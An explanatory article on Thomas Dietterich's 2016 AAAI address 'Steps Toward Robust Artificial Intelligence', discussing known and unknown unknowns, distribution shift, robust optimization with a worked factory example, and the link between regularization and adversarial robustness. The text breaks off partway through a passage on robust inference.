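# Dietterich's "Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence": the 2016 agenda and what became of it

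## What did Dietterich propose in 2016, and why?

The computer scientist Thomas G. Dietterich gave "Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence" on 14 February 2016 as his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He asked how AI systems can act safely when their knowledge of the world is uncertain or incomplete, and listed eight ideas in response. Four deal with uncertainties that a system represents and can reason about ("known unknowns"), and four with things that matter but that the system does not represent at all ("unknown unknowns"). A robust system, in this sense, keeps working acceptably when its model of the world is wrong or incomplete, or when conditions change.

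Dietterich gave the talk at AAAI's annual conference in Phoenix, Arizona. The date in his own list, *Talks by Thomas G. Dietterich*, is the day the conference's technical programme opened. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) appeared in October 2017, in the autumn issue of the society's journal, AI Magazine. It is an updated version of the talk, not a transcript, and one of the successes it cites, the poker program Libratus beating four leading professionals, happened a year after the talk.

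### The speaker and his title

Dietterich took his doctorate at Stanford in 1984 and joined Oregon State University the following year. AIhub, a website about AI research, describes him as best known for ensemble methods, which combine the predictions of several learned models. He was the founding president of the International Machine Learning Society and spent six years as executive editor of the journal Machine Learning. Much of his applied work is in ecology, and the address uses some examples from that field, including stream insects and endangered species.

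The title honours Marvin Minsky, who had died three weeks before the talk. Minsky co-wrote the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer school, from which the field took its name. His essay *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky, 1961) divided the field's problems into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. He later recalled that the essay, with its 300 references, had helped to establish AI as a serious subject. Dietterich added "Robust" to the title, and the essay already contains some of the reasons for doing so. Minsky wrote that simple learning systems are useful only in situations that recur and "cannot cope with any significant novelty". He also doubted that any single mechanism would make an efficient general problem-solver, and expected an intelligent machine to need several kinds.

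Dietterich opened with a remark Minsky made to the literary agent John Brockman. Minsky said that almost any error paralyses a typical computer program, whereas a person whose first method fails will find another. Dietterich returned to this contrast throughout the address.

### Models, classifiers and the condition behind every guarantee

Here, a model is a representation of the world that a system uses to predict or decide. People write some models by hand, such as a route planner's map, and build others from data. A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "cat" for a photograph or "spam" for an email. To build one, engineers collect training data, usually a large set of examples labelled with the right answers, and run an algorithm that adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until it gets most of those examples right. They then measure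 its error rate on examples not used in training.

That error rate is trustworthy for the same reason that an opinion poll is. A pollster who questions a random sample of Norwegians can estimate the views of Norwegians, within a margin of error that statisticians can calculate, but can't draw conclusions about Swedes. In machine learning, the counterpart of the population is a probability distribution, which describes which inputs occur and how often. Dietterich writes P_train for the distribution that supplied the training examples and P_test for the one that the classifier meets in use. Mathematicians can prove that a classifier with a low error on enough training examples will probably have a low error in use, but the proof assumes that P_train = P_test. Dietterich points out that learning theory provides no guarantee when the two differ, which researchers call distribution shift.

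An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a car's vision system misreads 2 percent of daytime pictures and 40 percent of night-time ones. If 95 percent of the pictures in training and testing come from daytime, the engineers will measure an error rate of about 4 percent. In a taxi that works half its hours in the dark, the rate rises to 21 percent. The classifier is the same, and the original measurement was correct for the pictures it covered. Engineers could fix this by training on more night pictures. Objects that appear nowhere in the training data are a worse problem.

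### Why the question had become urgent

Dietterich began his case for urgency by describing recent progress in AI. Google's speech recognizer got 23 percent of words wrong in 2013 and 8 percent in 2015. On ImageNet, a test in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories, the top-5 error rate (the share of photographs for which the right label is not among the program's five best guesses) fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 6.7 percent in 2014. Machine translation and reasoning software had improved too. Programs for satisfiability, the problem of finding values that meet a long list of logical constraints at once, could handle problems a thousand times larger in 2010 than in 1998. The size of the poker games that programs could solve grew by eight orders of magnitude between 2003 and 2014, and Dietterich credited only three of those to faster hardware.

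All these figures measure performance on well-defined test problems. ImageNet's test pictures, for instance, came from the same kind of collection as its training pictures, so a falling error rate there is weak evidence of how a program will handle something unfamiliar. Yet this kind of success encouraged companies and governments to put AI in charge of tasks where mistakes are more dangerous. In most earlier applications, mistakes had done little harm. In *Rise of Concerns About AI*, a 2015 video interview from Communications of the ACM, Dietterich contrasted a phone assistant that gives the wrong start time for a film with a self-driving car that crashes.

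He named five uses of AI in which mistakes would kill people or lose a great deal of money. Self-driving cars had received the most press, and he thought they could greatly reduce deaths on the road. But learned vision systems sometimes make errors that no human would make, and he asked how many of those society would tolerate. In surgery, engineers were moving from remotely steered instruments to near-complete automation of certain steps, such as LASIK eye procedures and the suturing of soft tissue. Automated trading runs too fast for anyone to check each trade, and it had already magnified swings in the market. On the power grid, researchers were developing AI to balance wind and solar power against steadier sources and to respond to equipment failures before they caused large blackouts.

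Autonomous weapons were the last of the five, and the only one on which Dietterich took a political position. A single flaw, copied across a robot force, could lead every machine in it to attack the wrong targets. He opposed putting such weapons on the battlefield until there were strong guarantees for the combined system of human and robot, and he thought a treaty banning them would be safer.

### Five kinds of robustness, of which he took up two

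High-stakes systems, he said, need to withstand at least five kinds of trouble:

- mistakes by the people who operate them, since a surgeon and a surgical robot act jointly
- badly specified goals, as when a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as soon as possible and the car takes the order literally
- cyberattack
- errors in the system's model of the world
- aspects of the world that the model leaves out

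*Rise of Concerns About AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), a magazine column Dietterich wrote with the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, had sorted the risks of AI into bugs, cyberattacks, literal-minded obedience (which they called the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem), awkward handovers between people and machines, and effects on jobs and wealth. It treated unforeseen situations as one of several difficulties under bugs. In the February 2016 list, wrong and incomplete models made up two of the five items. Economic effects were no longer included, which is reasonable because they are not a property of any one system.

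The address covers only the last two items in the 2016 list, errors in the model and unmodelled phenomena. Dietterich considered it practically impossible to remove every error from a model. A robot's estimate of its own position, for example, is never exact. Unmodelled phenomena interested him most, because they would remain even if engineers solved the other four problems. He also had funding to study them. According to Kumar's *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (2016), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, recommended a $200,000 grant for his project on detecting and explaining anomalies.

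A drawback of this choice is that most of the rest of the address assumes the system is pursuing the right goal. A car that had an excellent model of the road but took "as soon as possible" literally would pass nearly every test based on the eight ideas.

### Three periods of AI

Dietterich divided the history of AI into three periods to explain why unmodelled phenomena deserved attention in 2016. From 1958 to 1984, the field worked on known knowns, problems where the program had every relevant fact, such as theorem proving, chess, checkers, and planning in toy worlds made of blocks. A chess program might still be unsure which move was best, but it could find out by computing for longer.

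The period of the known unknowns began around 1980, with applications such as medical diagnosis, where a doctor has to infer a disease from symptoms and test results. Judea Pearl and his colleagues found practical ways to do this with probability theory. The modeller lists the uncertain variables, assigns a probability to every combination of their values (a joint probability distribution), and revises those probabilities as observations come in. This became the dominant method. But a disease missing from the list has no probability to revise, however strongly the symptoms point to it.

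Dietterich believed that AI had entered a third period, of the unknown unknowns, in which programs would have to act sensibly when they met things outside their models. This is loose as history, because his dates for the first two periods overlap and he has the second running "to the present". Researchers also had methods for the problems that gave the first two periods their names, but mostly had none for unknown unknowns. His claim reads better as a statement of where he wanted the field to go. The technical summary of his grant uses the same three steps in that way, ending with the unknown unknowns as a critical challenge for future systems.

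### Why the best plan is often a fragile one

Before presenting his eight ideas, Dietterich discussed how computer scientists like to state problems as optimizations, a habit they rarely question. They choose a quantity to maximize or minimize, specify the limits, and search for the best solution. This makes clear what counts as a solution and lets people prove that a program finds one, but it assumes that the quantity and the limits are correct.

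The problem is easiest to see in linear programming, where the quantity being optimized and the limits are all straight-line functions of the choices being made. Some direction always improves such a quantity, so the search continues until it reaches a limit, and the optimum lies on the edge of the feasible region, the set of all plans that the limits allow. For example, if a haulier wants to move as much gravel as possible over a bridge and estimates the bridge's limit at 10 tonnes, the optimal load is exactly 10 tonnes. If the true limit is 9.8 tonnes, that load breaks the bridge, while a more cautious load of 8 tonnes would not.

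Dietterich goes further and says that the model is most likely to be wrong at the edge. He gives no evidence for this, but it is plausible because people mostly collect data under ordinary conditions, and the edge is where those conditions end. The argument is also weaker for problems whose best solution lies well inside the limits, where a small mistake about a limit changes nothing. His other example, overfitting, does not depend on edges. If an algorithm picks the model that makes the training data most probable, that model tends to fit accidents of the sample and to predict badly on new cases.

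Dietterich contrasted this with biology. Natural selection favours organisms that survived a complicated and uncertain environment, though any internal models they have may be incomplete and not very accurate. Species keep diverse populations, and individuals have built-in redundancy. Many organisms, for example, have several metabolic pathways for making a critical molecule, and humans have two copies of most genes. Organisms also spread out, so a drought or a fire in one place does not kill them all. Dietterich summarised the lesson as "You can't overfit if you don't optimize" in *Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a set of slides for a later talk.

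The comparison is only suggestive. Evolution makes populations robust by letting a great many individuals die, which is not a suitable model for a fleet of cars with passengers in them. Engineers can, however, build in redundancy and diversity without sacrificing anyone, and both reappear in the address as the idea of keeping a portfolio of methods. Dietterich also kept optimization. By his own account, his first four ideas all work by building robustness into it.

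### The eight ideas

| | Idea | Meant for | In plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robust optimization | Known unknowns | Choose the plan that does best when an imagined adversary, within a budget, sets the uncertain quantities as badly as it can. |
| 2 | Regularization | Known unknowns | Penalize complicated models during learning, so that they fit the accidents of the data less closely. |
| 3 | Risk-sensitive objectives | Known unknowns | Judge a plan by its bad outcomes as well as by its average. |
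| 4 | Robust inference | Known unknowns | Draw conclusions that hold up across a range of plausible probabilities. |
| 5 | Detecting model failures | Unknown unknowns | Check whether the model still fits before acting on it. |
| 6 | Causal models | Unknown unknowns | Model what an action would bring about, beyond what tends to occur together. |
| 7 | Portfolio methods | Unknown unknowns | Keep several different ways of doing a task, in case one fails. |
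| 8 | Expanding the model | Unknown unknowns | Give the system more knowledge, so that it leaves out less of the world. |

None of the eight ideas was new in 2016. Dietterich drew on work that was years and sometimes decades old, from the largely separate fields of operations research, statistics, logic and computer vision. His contribution was to bring the ideas together and consider which kind of ignorance each one guards against. He called the list incomplete, and the 2017 slides end with a call for many more ideas.

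Readers may expect the eight ideas to include a competence model, a system's estimate of how likely it is to succeed on a given case, but they do not. The nearest thing in Dietterich's writing from that time is in the 2015 column, where he and Horvitz suggested that a separate process might monitor a system's actions, check them against its designers' intentions, and step in or raise an alert when something looked wrong.

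## What separates a known unknown from an unknown unknown?

For Dietterich, whether something is a known unknown or an unknown unknown depends on the system's model, not on what people know. His group at Oregon State University, for example, trained a vision system to sort photographs of stream insects into 54 groups, because the mix of insects in a stream indicates its health. The nets used to collect the insects also bring up leaves, twigs, worms and insects from outside the 54 groups. Any biologist can recognise a leaf, but the classifier has no category for one. Its training divided the whole space of possible images into 54 regions, so it labels every leaf as some kind of insect. Rejecting low-confidence answers did not solve the problem, because the system still rejected more than 20 percent of the familiar images and accepted more than 20 percent of the novel ones.

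Suppose the classifier did have a leaf category, and scored a blurred picture as 60 percent likely to be a leaf and 40 percent likely to be a stonefly. The object's identity would be a known unknown, because the system could weigh the two possibilities or ask for a better picture.

Some mistakes fit neither term well. In the earlier example of the haulier whose bridge has an estimated limit of 10 tonnes, the exact limit is a known unknown if the planning program stores it as somewhere between 9 and 11 tonnes. A flood that washes the bridge away is an unknown unknown if the program has no way to represent it. But if the program stores the limit as exactly 10 tonnes and the true figure is 9.8, the model includes the limit without any uncertainty about it. Dietterich calls this an error in the model, and the methods he offers for such errors are the ones for known unknowns. Those methods need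 a range, so they help only once an engineer doubts the figure.

### Why nobody can finish the model

Dietterich argues that it is impossible to put everything into the model, and he relies on two problems that AI researchers named long ago.

The qualification problem is that nobody can list every condition that must hold for an action to succeed. For a car engine to start, there must be fuel in the tank and charge in the battery, each component must work, and there must be no potato in the tail pipe. An engineer can add potatoes to the list, but rags, wasps' nests and packed snow can also block the pipe. The ramification problem is that nobody can list every consequence of an action. Starting the engine uses fuel and warms the bonnet, and it may also wake a neighbour or injure a cat asleep under the car.

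He adds that a complete model would be undesirable even if it were possible, because a learned model's error rises with its complexity and falls with the amount of training data. A model of everything would therefore need an enormous amount of data.

The impossibility argument is sound for any system that acts in the physical world, but it doesn't apply to chess, where the rules settle every relevant fact. It doesn't show that any particular condition is impossible for an engineer to add. It also doesn't establish how much the omissions matter. Almost all the conditions missing from anyone's list hold almost all the time, so a car usually starts even though nobody can list everything that could stop it.

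### The four regions of 2024

Eight years after the address, Dietterich gave a progress report at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, replaced the single line with four regions, one inside another:

- the task, meaning the problems the system has to handle to do its job
- the modelled universe, which is everything the system's categories and features can represent
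- the known universe, which is everything the designer knows
- the possible universe, a presumably unbounded space of further possibilities

A narrow AI system models no more of the world than its task requires. The insect classifier was narrow because its training kept only the features that helped tell the 54 groups apart.

In 2016, everything outside the model was in one category. The 2024 picture splits that category into things the designer knows about but left out and things the designer has never thought of. An engineer can add a known omission to the model if it seems worth the trouble. Nobody can add something they haven't thought of, so the system needs some more general protection.

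A broken sensor resembles two of Dietterich's examples, a flat tyre and a loss of power steering. Engineers know that sensors break, so a broken sensor is in the known region. It is in the modelled region only if the software can represent the possibility that a reading is false. Otherwise, the software treats a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees as a sign of steady mild weather.

There are about 76,000 species of freshwater insect in the world and 1,200 in the United States, so most species that are new to the classifier are familiar to some entomologist. These species are known but not modelled. A species that no one has described belongs to the possible region, though even then the designer is not wholly ignorant, because entomologists know that undescribed species exist.

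Dietterich uses the Onewheel, an electric board with a single fat wheel in the middle, as an example of an object that is new to automated cars. For a car designed before the board was invented, the Onewheel was in the possible region. It entered the known region when the designers heard of it, though nothing in the car had changed. Whether it is in the modelled region depends on whether the car's features can represent it. Dietterich expects that a Onewheel would still be novel to a vision system trained on very broad data, but that the system would have the right features to represent it and separate it from familiar objects. So a system can model a thing, in his 2024 sense, without having a category for it, which is a looser test than the one the insect classifier failed.

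He also thinks that foundation models, which are trained on broad data and then used for many tasks, make the modelled region nearly identical to the known one, although he warns that what they learn may be unreliable. The nested picture fits these models less well, because a model trained on much of the text on the internet can represent many things that none of its designers has read about. "Known" then has to mean known to somebody, and no single designer can check what is missing.

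### Other uses of the phrase

Donald Rumsfeld, the US secretary of defense, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous at a Pentagon briefing in early 2002, when a journalist asked him about reports of no direct link between Saddam Hussein's government and terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. In his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, he explains known unknowns as gaps in our knowledge that we know exist, such as the exact extent of Iran's nuclear programme. Unknown unknowns are gaps that we don't know exist, and his example is the attacks of 11 September 2001.

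Rumsfeld was talking about what people know, so by his definition the leaf in the net is a known known. He had heard a version of the phrase in the late 1990s from William Graham, a former head of NASA, when both sat on a commission on missile threats. Its members worried that some intelligence briefers treated a lack of information about an activity as a sign that it had not happened. The insect classifier has a similar fault, because it works as if nothing exists outside its list of categories.

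Eric Horvitz, who wrote the 2015 column with Dietterich, had already taken up the subject in his own AAAI presidential address, *Artificial Intelligence in the Open World* (Horvitz, 2008). He wanted agents that prosper despite "inescapable incompleteness in sensing, reasoning, and representation". This covers more than unknown unknowns. For example, a chess program that runs out of time has incomplete reasoning, but Dietterich puts chess among the known knowns. Only incomplete representation matches Dietterich's unknown unknowns.

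Machine-learning researchers also use "unknown unknown" for a kind of mistake they can count. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, call a classifier's low-confidence mistakes known unknowns and its high-confidence mistakes unknown unknowns. In their illustration, the training pictures show black dogs and white or brown cats. The classifier may rely on colour, which separates the two perfectly, and ignore noses and whiskers. It then labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

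The two definitions can give different results for the same case. This classifier can represent dogs, colour and nose shape, so in Dietterich's terms the white dog looks more like an error in the model than an omission from it. A leaf that the insect classifier labels as a stonefly with low confidence is an omission from the model, but it counts as a known unknown if confidence is the test. The confidence test also requires someone to choose a threshold.

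Lakkaraju and colleagues' program searches for mistakes among a model's confident predictions. It groups predictions with similar features and similar scores, then has a human labeller check a limited number of them, drawing more often from groups that have already yielded mistakes while still sampling the others. This works only if the mistakes cluster and the available features can distinguish the clusters. Without such features, they point out, no algorithm would do better than blind search.

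### A formal model of growing awareness

The most direct attempt to describe unknown unknowns mathematically comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent estimates how much reward it can expect from each situation, or state, and from each action in that state, up to the end of the current attempt, or episode. These estimates are called values, and the usual theory assumes that the agent's table of values has a row for every state from the start.

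Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, drop that assumption. Their agent starts with rows for only some of the states, which they call its aware domain, and proceeds as follows:

1. In a state that has a row, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value. These estimates are deliberately optimistic.
2. If it lands in a state that has no row, it takes the action with the highest average value across the states it already has. If turning left averages 3 and turning right averages 5, it turns right.
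3. When the episode ends, it adds a row for each new state and fills in the averages as starting values.
4. It then revises the new rows with experience, as it does the old ones, and never deletes them.

The average is meant to express a complete lack of information about the new state. It must also keep the estimates optimistic, because the learning method relies on the agent visiting states it overrates and correcting its estimates. The agent may never return to a state it underrates. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average is high enough, and that multiplying it by any constant below 1 can break the guarantee.

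Their main theorem is about regret, the total reward the agent loses compared with one that had followed the best possible policy from the start. For S states, A actions, H steps in an episode and T episodes, they prove that regret grows no faster than

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T

apart from constants and logarithms. The number of episodes appears only under a square root, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The last term is the price of starting with an incomplete table, since the algorithm they adapted has only the other two. By their own comparison, the new bound matches the old one only when H is no larger than A divided by S, which requires more actions than states. Many problems are the other way round. With 1,000 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the last term is 50 times the first.

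The theorem also depends on strong assumptions about the environment. Zhu and colleagues assume a "homeland condition": with high probability, no undiscovered state is worth more than the average of the known ones. They also assume that any action, taken anywhere, has some chance of leading to any state. The agent will therefore probably visit every state within the first √T episodes (for example, the first 100 out of 10,000). The list of actions never changes, and the number of states is finite. Each episode returns the agent to its starting point, so no discovery can destroy it, whereas a car that meets its first Onewheel at speed can't start over. Most important, the agent can always tell that a state is new, which the insect classifier failed to do.

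Zhu and colleagues present this as the first mathematical model of unknown unknowns in reinforcement learning, but *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) is a clear predecessor. It extended the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard description of reinforcement learning problems, to a decision-maker who is unaware of some states and actions. Halpern, Rong and Saxena thought that unknown states caused no major difficulty, since existing methods could cope when an action led to a new state, and they were more interested in unknown actions. One of their examples is a video-game player who doesn't know that the game responds to eye movements.

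Halpern and colleagues add a special action called "explore", which leaves the state unchanged and has some probability of revealing a new action. The outcome depends on how that probability changes as the search goes on. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the player will almost certainly find the missing action eventually. If the chance is 1 in 4 on the first attempt, 1 in 16 on the second, 1 in 64 on the third and so on, there is a 69 percent chance that the player will never find it. Halpern and colleagues prove that near-optimal play is impossible when discovery is too unlikely, possible but perhaps exponentially slow when it is somewhat likelier, and achievable in polynomial time when it is likely enough.

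### Does an "other" category move the line?

"Explore" is a placeholder for actions that the player can't name. Engineers can similarly add an "other" category to a classifier. The leaf then seems to stop being an unknown unknown, because the system can represent the possibility that an object is outside its list of categories.

This is partly right and can be very useful. An insect classifier with "other" as its 55th category can set the leaf aside for a biologist, and a car can brake for an "other" object in the road without identifying it. The incompleteness of the list is now a known unknown, but the contents of "other" are as unmodelled as before, which causes trouble as soon as the system has to calculate with them.

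Suppose a diagnostic program gives a 95 percent probability to the diseases on its list and 5 percent to "other". The patient has a symptom that occurs in 1 percent of cases of the listed diseases. To update its probabilities, the program also needs the symptom's frequency in unlisted diseases. If that frequency is also 1 percent, "other" stays at 5 percent. If it is 50 percent, "other" rises to 72 percent. Nobody can measure the frequency for diseases that nobody has listed, so the program's conclusion depends on a guess.

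Training an "other" category from examples has a related weakness, because the examples include only things that somebody thought of or happened to collect. A classifier that has seen leaves, twigs and worms under that label may learn to recognize only those, and still classify a scrap of plastic as a mayfly.

### What the remedies take for granted

As far as anyone has shown, every remedy for unknown unknowns requires something that the system already models. If they all do, that is a serious objection to the whole second half of Dietterich's list. The agent with growing awareness has to tell new states from old ones, the search for confident mistakes needs informative features, and a portfolio needs a list of methods. An alarm can't respond to a change that leaves every measurement the same, so software that relies only on cameras can't respond to ice that the cameras don't register.

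According to *Safe Behavior in Open Worlds*, the Future of Life Institute's summary of Dietterich's grant, a key principle of his team's planned work was that AI systems should consider as many variables as possible so that they can detect anomalous data and unknown side effects of their actions. That principle makes sense only if what a system can detect depends on what it measures.

A remedy can rely on assumptions without anticipating the specific problem it guards against. An alarm that measures outline and texture may go off at a leaf even if its designers never thought of leaves. A second method may succeed where the first failed, even if neither represents what went wrong.

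Sinclair-Desgagné (2023), in *Mining for Unknown Unknowns*, gives a small mathematical version of this point. He defines unknown unknowns as relevant future contingencies that lack a description in advance, which is close to Dietterich's possible region. He starts with a table that has objects as rows, attributes as columns, and a cross wherever an object has an attribute. Discoveries add rows, columns and crosses. He calls a new cross between an old row and an old column a "seed", and proves that seeds always lie among the blanks of the old table. A 1940 table of medicines and their effects, for example, would have had a blank where aspirin meets the prevention of blood clots, which later researchers filled in. The blanks are therefore a finite list of places to look. But the theorem guarantees a seed only if the discovery links an old object to an old attribute. An entirely new medicine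 with an entirely new effect matches no blank in the old table. Sinclair-Desgagné also leaves open whether the search would be practical.

The best reply to the objection is that partial coverage still helps. Dietterich wrote in 2017 that existing systems fail mainly because they have "a model of almost nothing". If so, most failures come from things that people know and the system leaves out, and a wider set of features helps with those even though it will never be complete. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 items in a stream sample fall outside the 54 groups, and an alarm catches 60 of them. The biologists' count then has 60 fewer wrongly included items, though they also have to check some insects from the 54 groups that set off the alarm by mistake.

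That reasoning works for a survey, where errors add up and each one is small, but it is weaker for a car, where one miss can kill somebody. It also fails if people assume that no alarm means nothing unfamiliar is there, much as the briefers on missile programmes did with their missing information. How far an operator can rely on a quiet alarm depends on how often it goes off when something unfamiliar is present, and researchers can measure that only with the unfamiliar things they have thought to test.

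## How does planning against an adversary guard against errors in a model?

Suppose an engineer gives the haulier's program a range of 9 to 11 tonnes for the bridge's limit instead of exactly 10. Under robust optimization, the first of Dietterich's eight ideas, the imagined adversary sets the limit at 9 tonnes, so the haulier loads 9.

Planning against an adversary is common sense when only one quantity is uncertain, and the mathematics matters only when many are. Dietterich argued that optimizing against an adversary connects all four of his ideas for known unknowns. The connection is exact in a special case for regularization, his second idea, and looser for robust inference, his fourth.

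### The adversary and its budget

The address starts from a linear programme with two quantities to choose, x₁ and x₂:

maximize J(x₁, x₂) subject to ax₁ + bx₂ ≤ r and cx₁ + dx₂ ≤ s

J is a straight-line function such as total output, and a, b, c, d, r and s are numbers that somebody has measured or guessed. In the robust version each of them gets a range (a lies in Uₐ, and so on), and the problem becomes

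max over x₁, x₂ of [min over a, b, c, d, r, s of J(x₁, x₂)], subject to the same limits

The planner moves first and the adversary second. Since a plan that breaks a limit is useless, the planner has to find one that stays within the limits for every setting the adversary might choose.

Dietterich warns that this often gives very poor plans, because the adversary can push every number to its worst value at once. The remedy is to give the adversary a budget, B. Each number becomes an estimate plus a shift, such as a + δₐ, and the sizes of the shifts may not add up to more than B.

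A budget makes sense because uncertain numbers rarely all turn out badly at once. Suppose a limit contains 20 uncertain numbers of equal importance, each with an even and independent chance of coming out high. All 20 come out high about once in a million times. A planner who prepares for any 14 of them to be high will fail only about 2 percent of the time, and can usually promise more output. These odds depend on independence, which may not hold in a factory, where one cold morning might slow every machine together.

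The address relies on Bertsimas and Thiele's 2006 tutorial, *Robust and Data-Driven Optimization*, for the method's theory. The tutorial covers planning with limited information about the uncertain quantities. If linear constraints define the ranges, the budgeted problem is still a linear programme, so computers can solve it easily.

### A worked example

Imagine a paint factory with a mixing machine and a filling machine, each available for 10 hours a day. A batch of gloss takes 2 hours to mix and 1 to fill, and a batch of matt takes 1 hour to mix and 2 to fill. The owner wants to make as many batches as possible:

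maximize x₁ + x₂ subject to 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 10 and x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 10, with x₁, x₂ ≥ 0

The best plan keeps both machines busy all day and makes 3.33 batches of each paint, 6.67 in total.

Now suppose each of the four times could be up to half an hour longer. If only the mixing time for gloss overruns, the mixer needs 2.5 × 3.33 + 3.33 = 11.67 hours, and the plan fails. If both mixing times overrun, the mixer needs 13.33 hours.

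An adversary without a budget raises all four times by half an hour. The limits become 2.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ ≤ 10 and 1.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ ≤ 10, and the best plan makes 2.5 batches of each paint, or 5.0 in total. This plan protects the owner completely against these errors but reduces output by a quarter.

With a total budget of 0.5 hours, the adversary can add half an hour to any one of the four times, or split it. Splitting never does more damage than the worst single overrun, so the plan only has to satisfy four limits:

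2.5x₁ + x₂ ≤ 10, 2x₁ + 1.5x₂ ≤ 10, 1.5x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 10, x₁ + 2.5x₂ ≤ 10

These are all straight lines, and larger budgeted problems stay easy for the same reason. With a budget of 0.5, the best plan makes 10 / 3.5 = 2.86 batches of each paint, or 5.71 in total. With a budget of 1, the adversary can delay both jobs on one machine by the full half hour, and the best total falls to 5.0. A larger budget has no further effect because no machine has more than two jobs to delay. For budgets B between 0 and 1, the best total is 20 / (3 + B).

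| Budget B (hours) | Batches planned | Hours a machine needs if both its jobs overrun fully |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.67 | 13.3 |
| 0.25 | 6.15 | 12.3 |
| 0.5 | 5.71 | 11.4 |
| 0.75 | 5.33 | 10.7 |
| 1 or more | 5.00 | 10.0 |

Dietterich recommends solving the problem for several values of B to map this trade-off. The mathematics does not determine which row of the table the owner should choose, because that depends on how the owner weighs lost output against the consequences of a failed day.

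Some of the loss comes from having to commit to a plan early. If the owner knew in advance that only the mixing time for matt would overrun, by the full half hour, the factory could make 2 batches of gloss and 4 of matt, for a total of 6.0 instead of 5.71. So it may be worth paying to find out which times will overrun.

### Regularization as a defence against moved data

Regularization looks at first like a different subject. A learning algorithm normally picks the model h with the smallest total loss on the training examples, where loss measures how bad each prediction is. To reduce overfitting, engineers instead minimize

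loss on the training examples + λ‖h‖

where ‖h‖ measures how complicated the model is and λ sets how much that counts. At λ = 0 the penalty vanishes, and as λ grows without limit every coefficient in the model shrinks to zero. Engineers usually choose λ by trying several values on data they have held back.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that, for the support vector machine, the penalty in this formula is equivalent to defending against an adversary who moves the training data, even though the formula itself includes no adversary.

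A linear support vector machine separates two categories with a straight boundary. It gives each input x a score, w·x + b, and the sign of the score decides the category. The correct label y is either +1 or −1, and the hinge loss for each example is max(1 − y(w·x + b), 0). This loss is zero when the score has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1, and it rises steadily as the score moves from there toward the wrong side. The regularized version minimizes the sum of these losses plus c‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the vector w and measures how steeply the score changes as an input moves.

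In the robust version there is no penalty. Instead, the adversary may move the training points before anyone adds up the losses, as long as the distances sum to no more than c. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Moving a point by a distance d changes its score by at most ‖w‖d, so its loss rises by at most ‖w‖d.
2. Over all the points, the adversary can therefore add at most c‖w‖.
3. If some point is already on the wrong side of the boundary, the adversary can add exactly that much. The point's loss is on the rising part of the hinge, so spending the whole budget on pushing it further the wrong way adds c‖w‖.
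4. The worst-case loss of any boundary is thus its ordinary loss plus c‖w‖, which is the regularized formula. The same boundary minimizes both.

Step 3 requires non-separable data, meaning that no straight boundary classifies every training point correctly. The address omits this condition. Without it, the adversary may use its budget on points so far on the correct side that moving them does no harm, and c‖w‖ is only an upper bound on the damage. For example, if ‖w‖ is 1 and every point scores 3 on the correct side, a budget of 1 does no harm, but the penalty still adds 1.

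The penalty also depends on how the adversary's moves are measured, and each measure has its own "dual" penalty. If moves are measured by Euclidean distance, the penalty is the length of w. If they are measured by the largest change to any single feature of a point, the penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The usual support vector machine penalizes the squared length of w. Xu and colleagues note that this gives the same solutions for a suitably changed λ, but λ is then no longer the adversary's budget.

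All the training points have to share one budget. If each of 1,000 points could move by c at the same time, the penalty could be up to 1,000 times larger, which Xu and colleagues call overly conservative. They also suggest ways of setting c from the data. One is to split the training examples in half, treat one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and measure how far the points have moved. This gives the penalty a physical meaning, but it still assumes that future disturbances will resemble past ones.

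The result also gives limited protection against distribution shift. If new data are moved copies of the training data, their labels stay the same, and the total movement is within the budget, the penalty covers the extra loss even though P_train and P_test differ. No budget of this kind covers a leaf in the insect net, because a leaf is not a slightly altered stonefly.

### Does the result extend to deep networks?

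Similar equivalences hold for other linear methods, including lasso and ridge regression, which are standard ways to fit a line to data with a penalty on the coefficients (*Understanding Adversarial Training*, 2015). Support vector machines can also draw curved boundaries, by using a "kernel" to place the data in a richer space and drawing a straight boundary there. Xu and colleagues extend their theorem to kernels, with the adversary moving points in the richer space. But under the widely used Gaussian kernel the data are always separable, so only the upper bound holds.

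Deep networks are harder because step 1 of the proof relies on the score changing at the same rate everywhere. In a deep network the rate varies with the input, and a penalty on the overall size of the weights doesn't track it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) proves an exact match for linear functions, but only an asymptotic one for some smooth functions. *On the regularized risk of distributionally robust learning over deep neural networks* (2021) derives a connection between a family of robust learning problems and a family of penalties for ResNets, a common type of deep network. Neither result shows that the routine weight penalty on a deep network guarantees robustness against an adversary with a known budget. Experiments have since shown that penalizing a deep network's weights and planning against an adversary can give different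 results.

### Conclusions that survive a range of probabilities

Robust inference applies the same caution to conclusions. Suppose a disease affects between 1 and 5 percent of patients, and a test detects 90 percent of cases but comes out positive for 10 percent of healthy people. After a positive result, the probability of disease is 8 percent if the lower figure is right and 32 percent if the higher one is.

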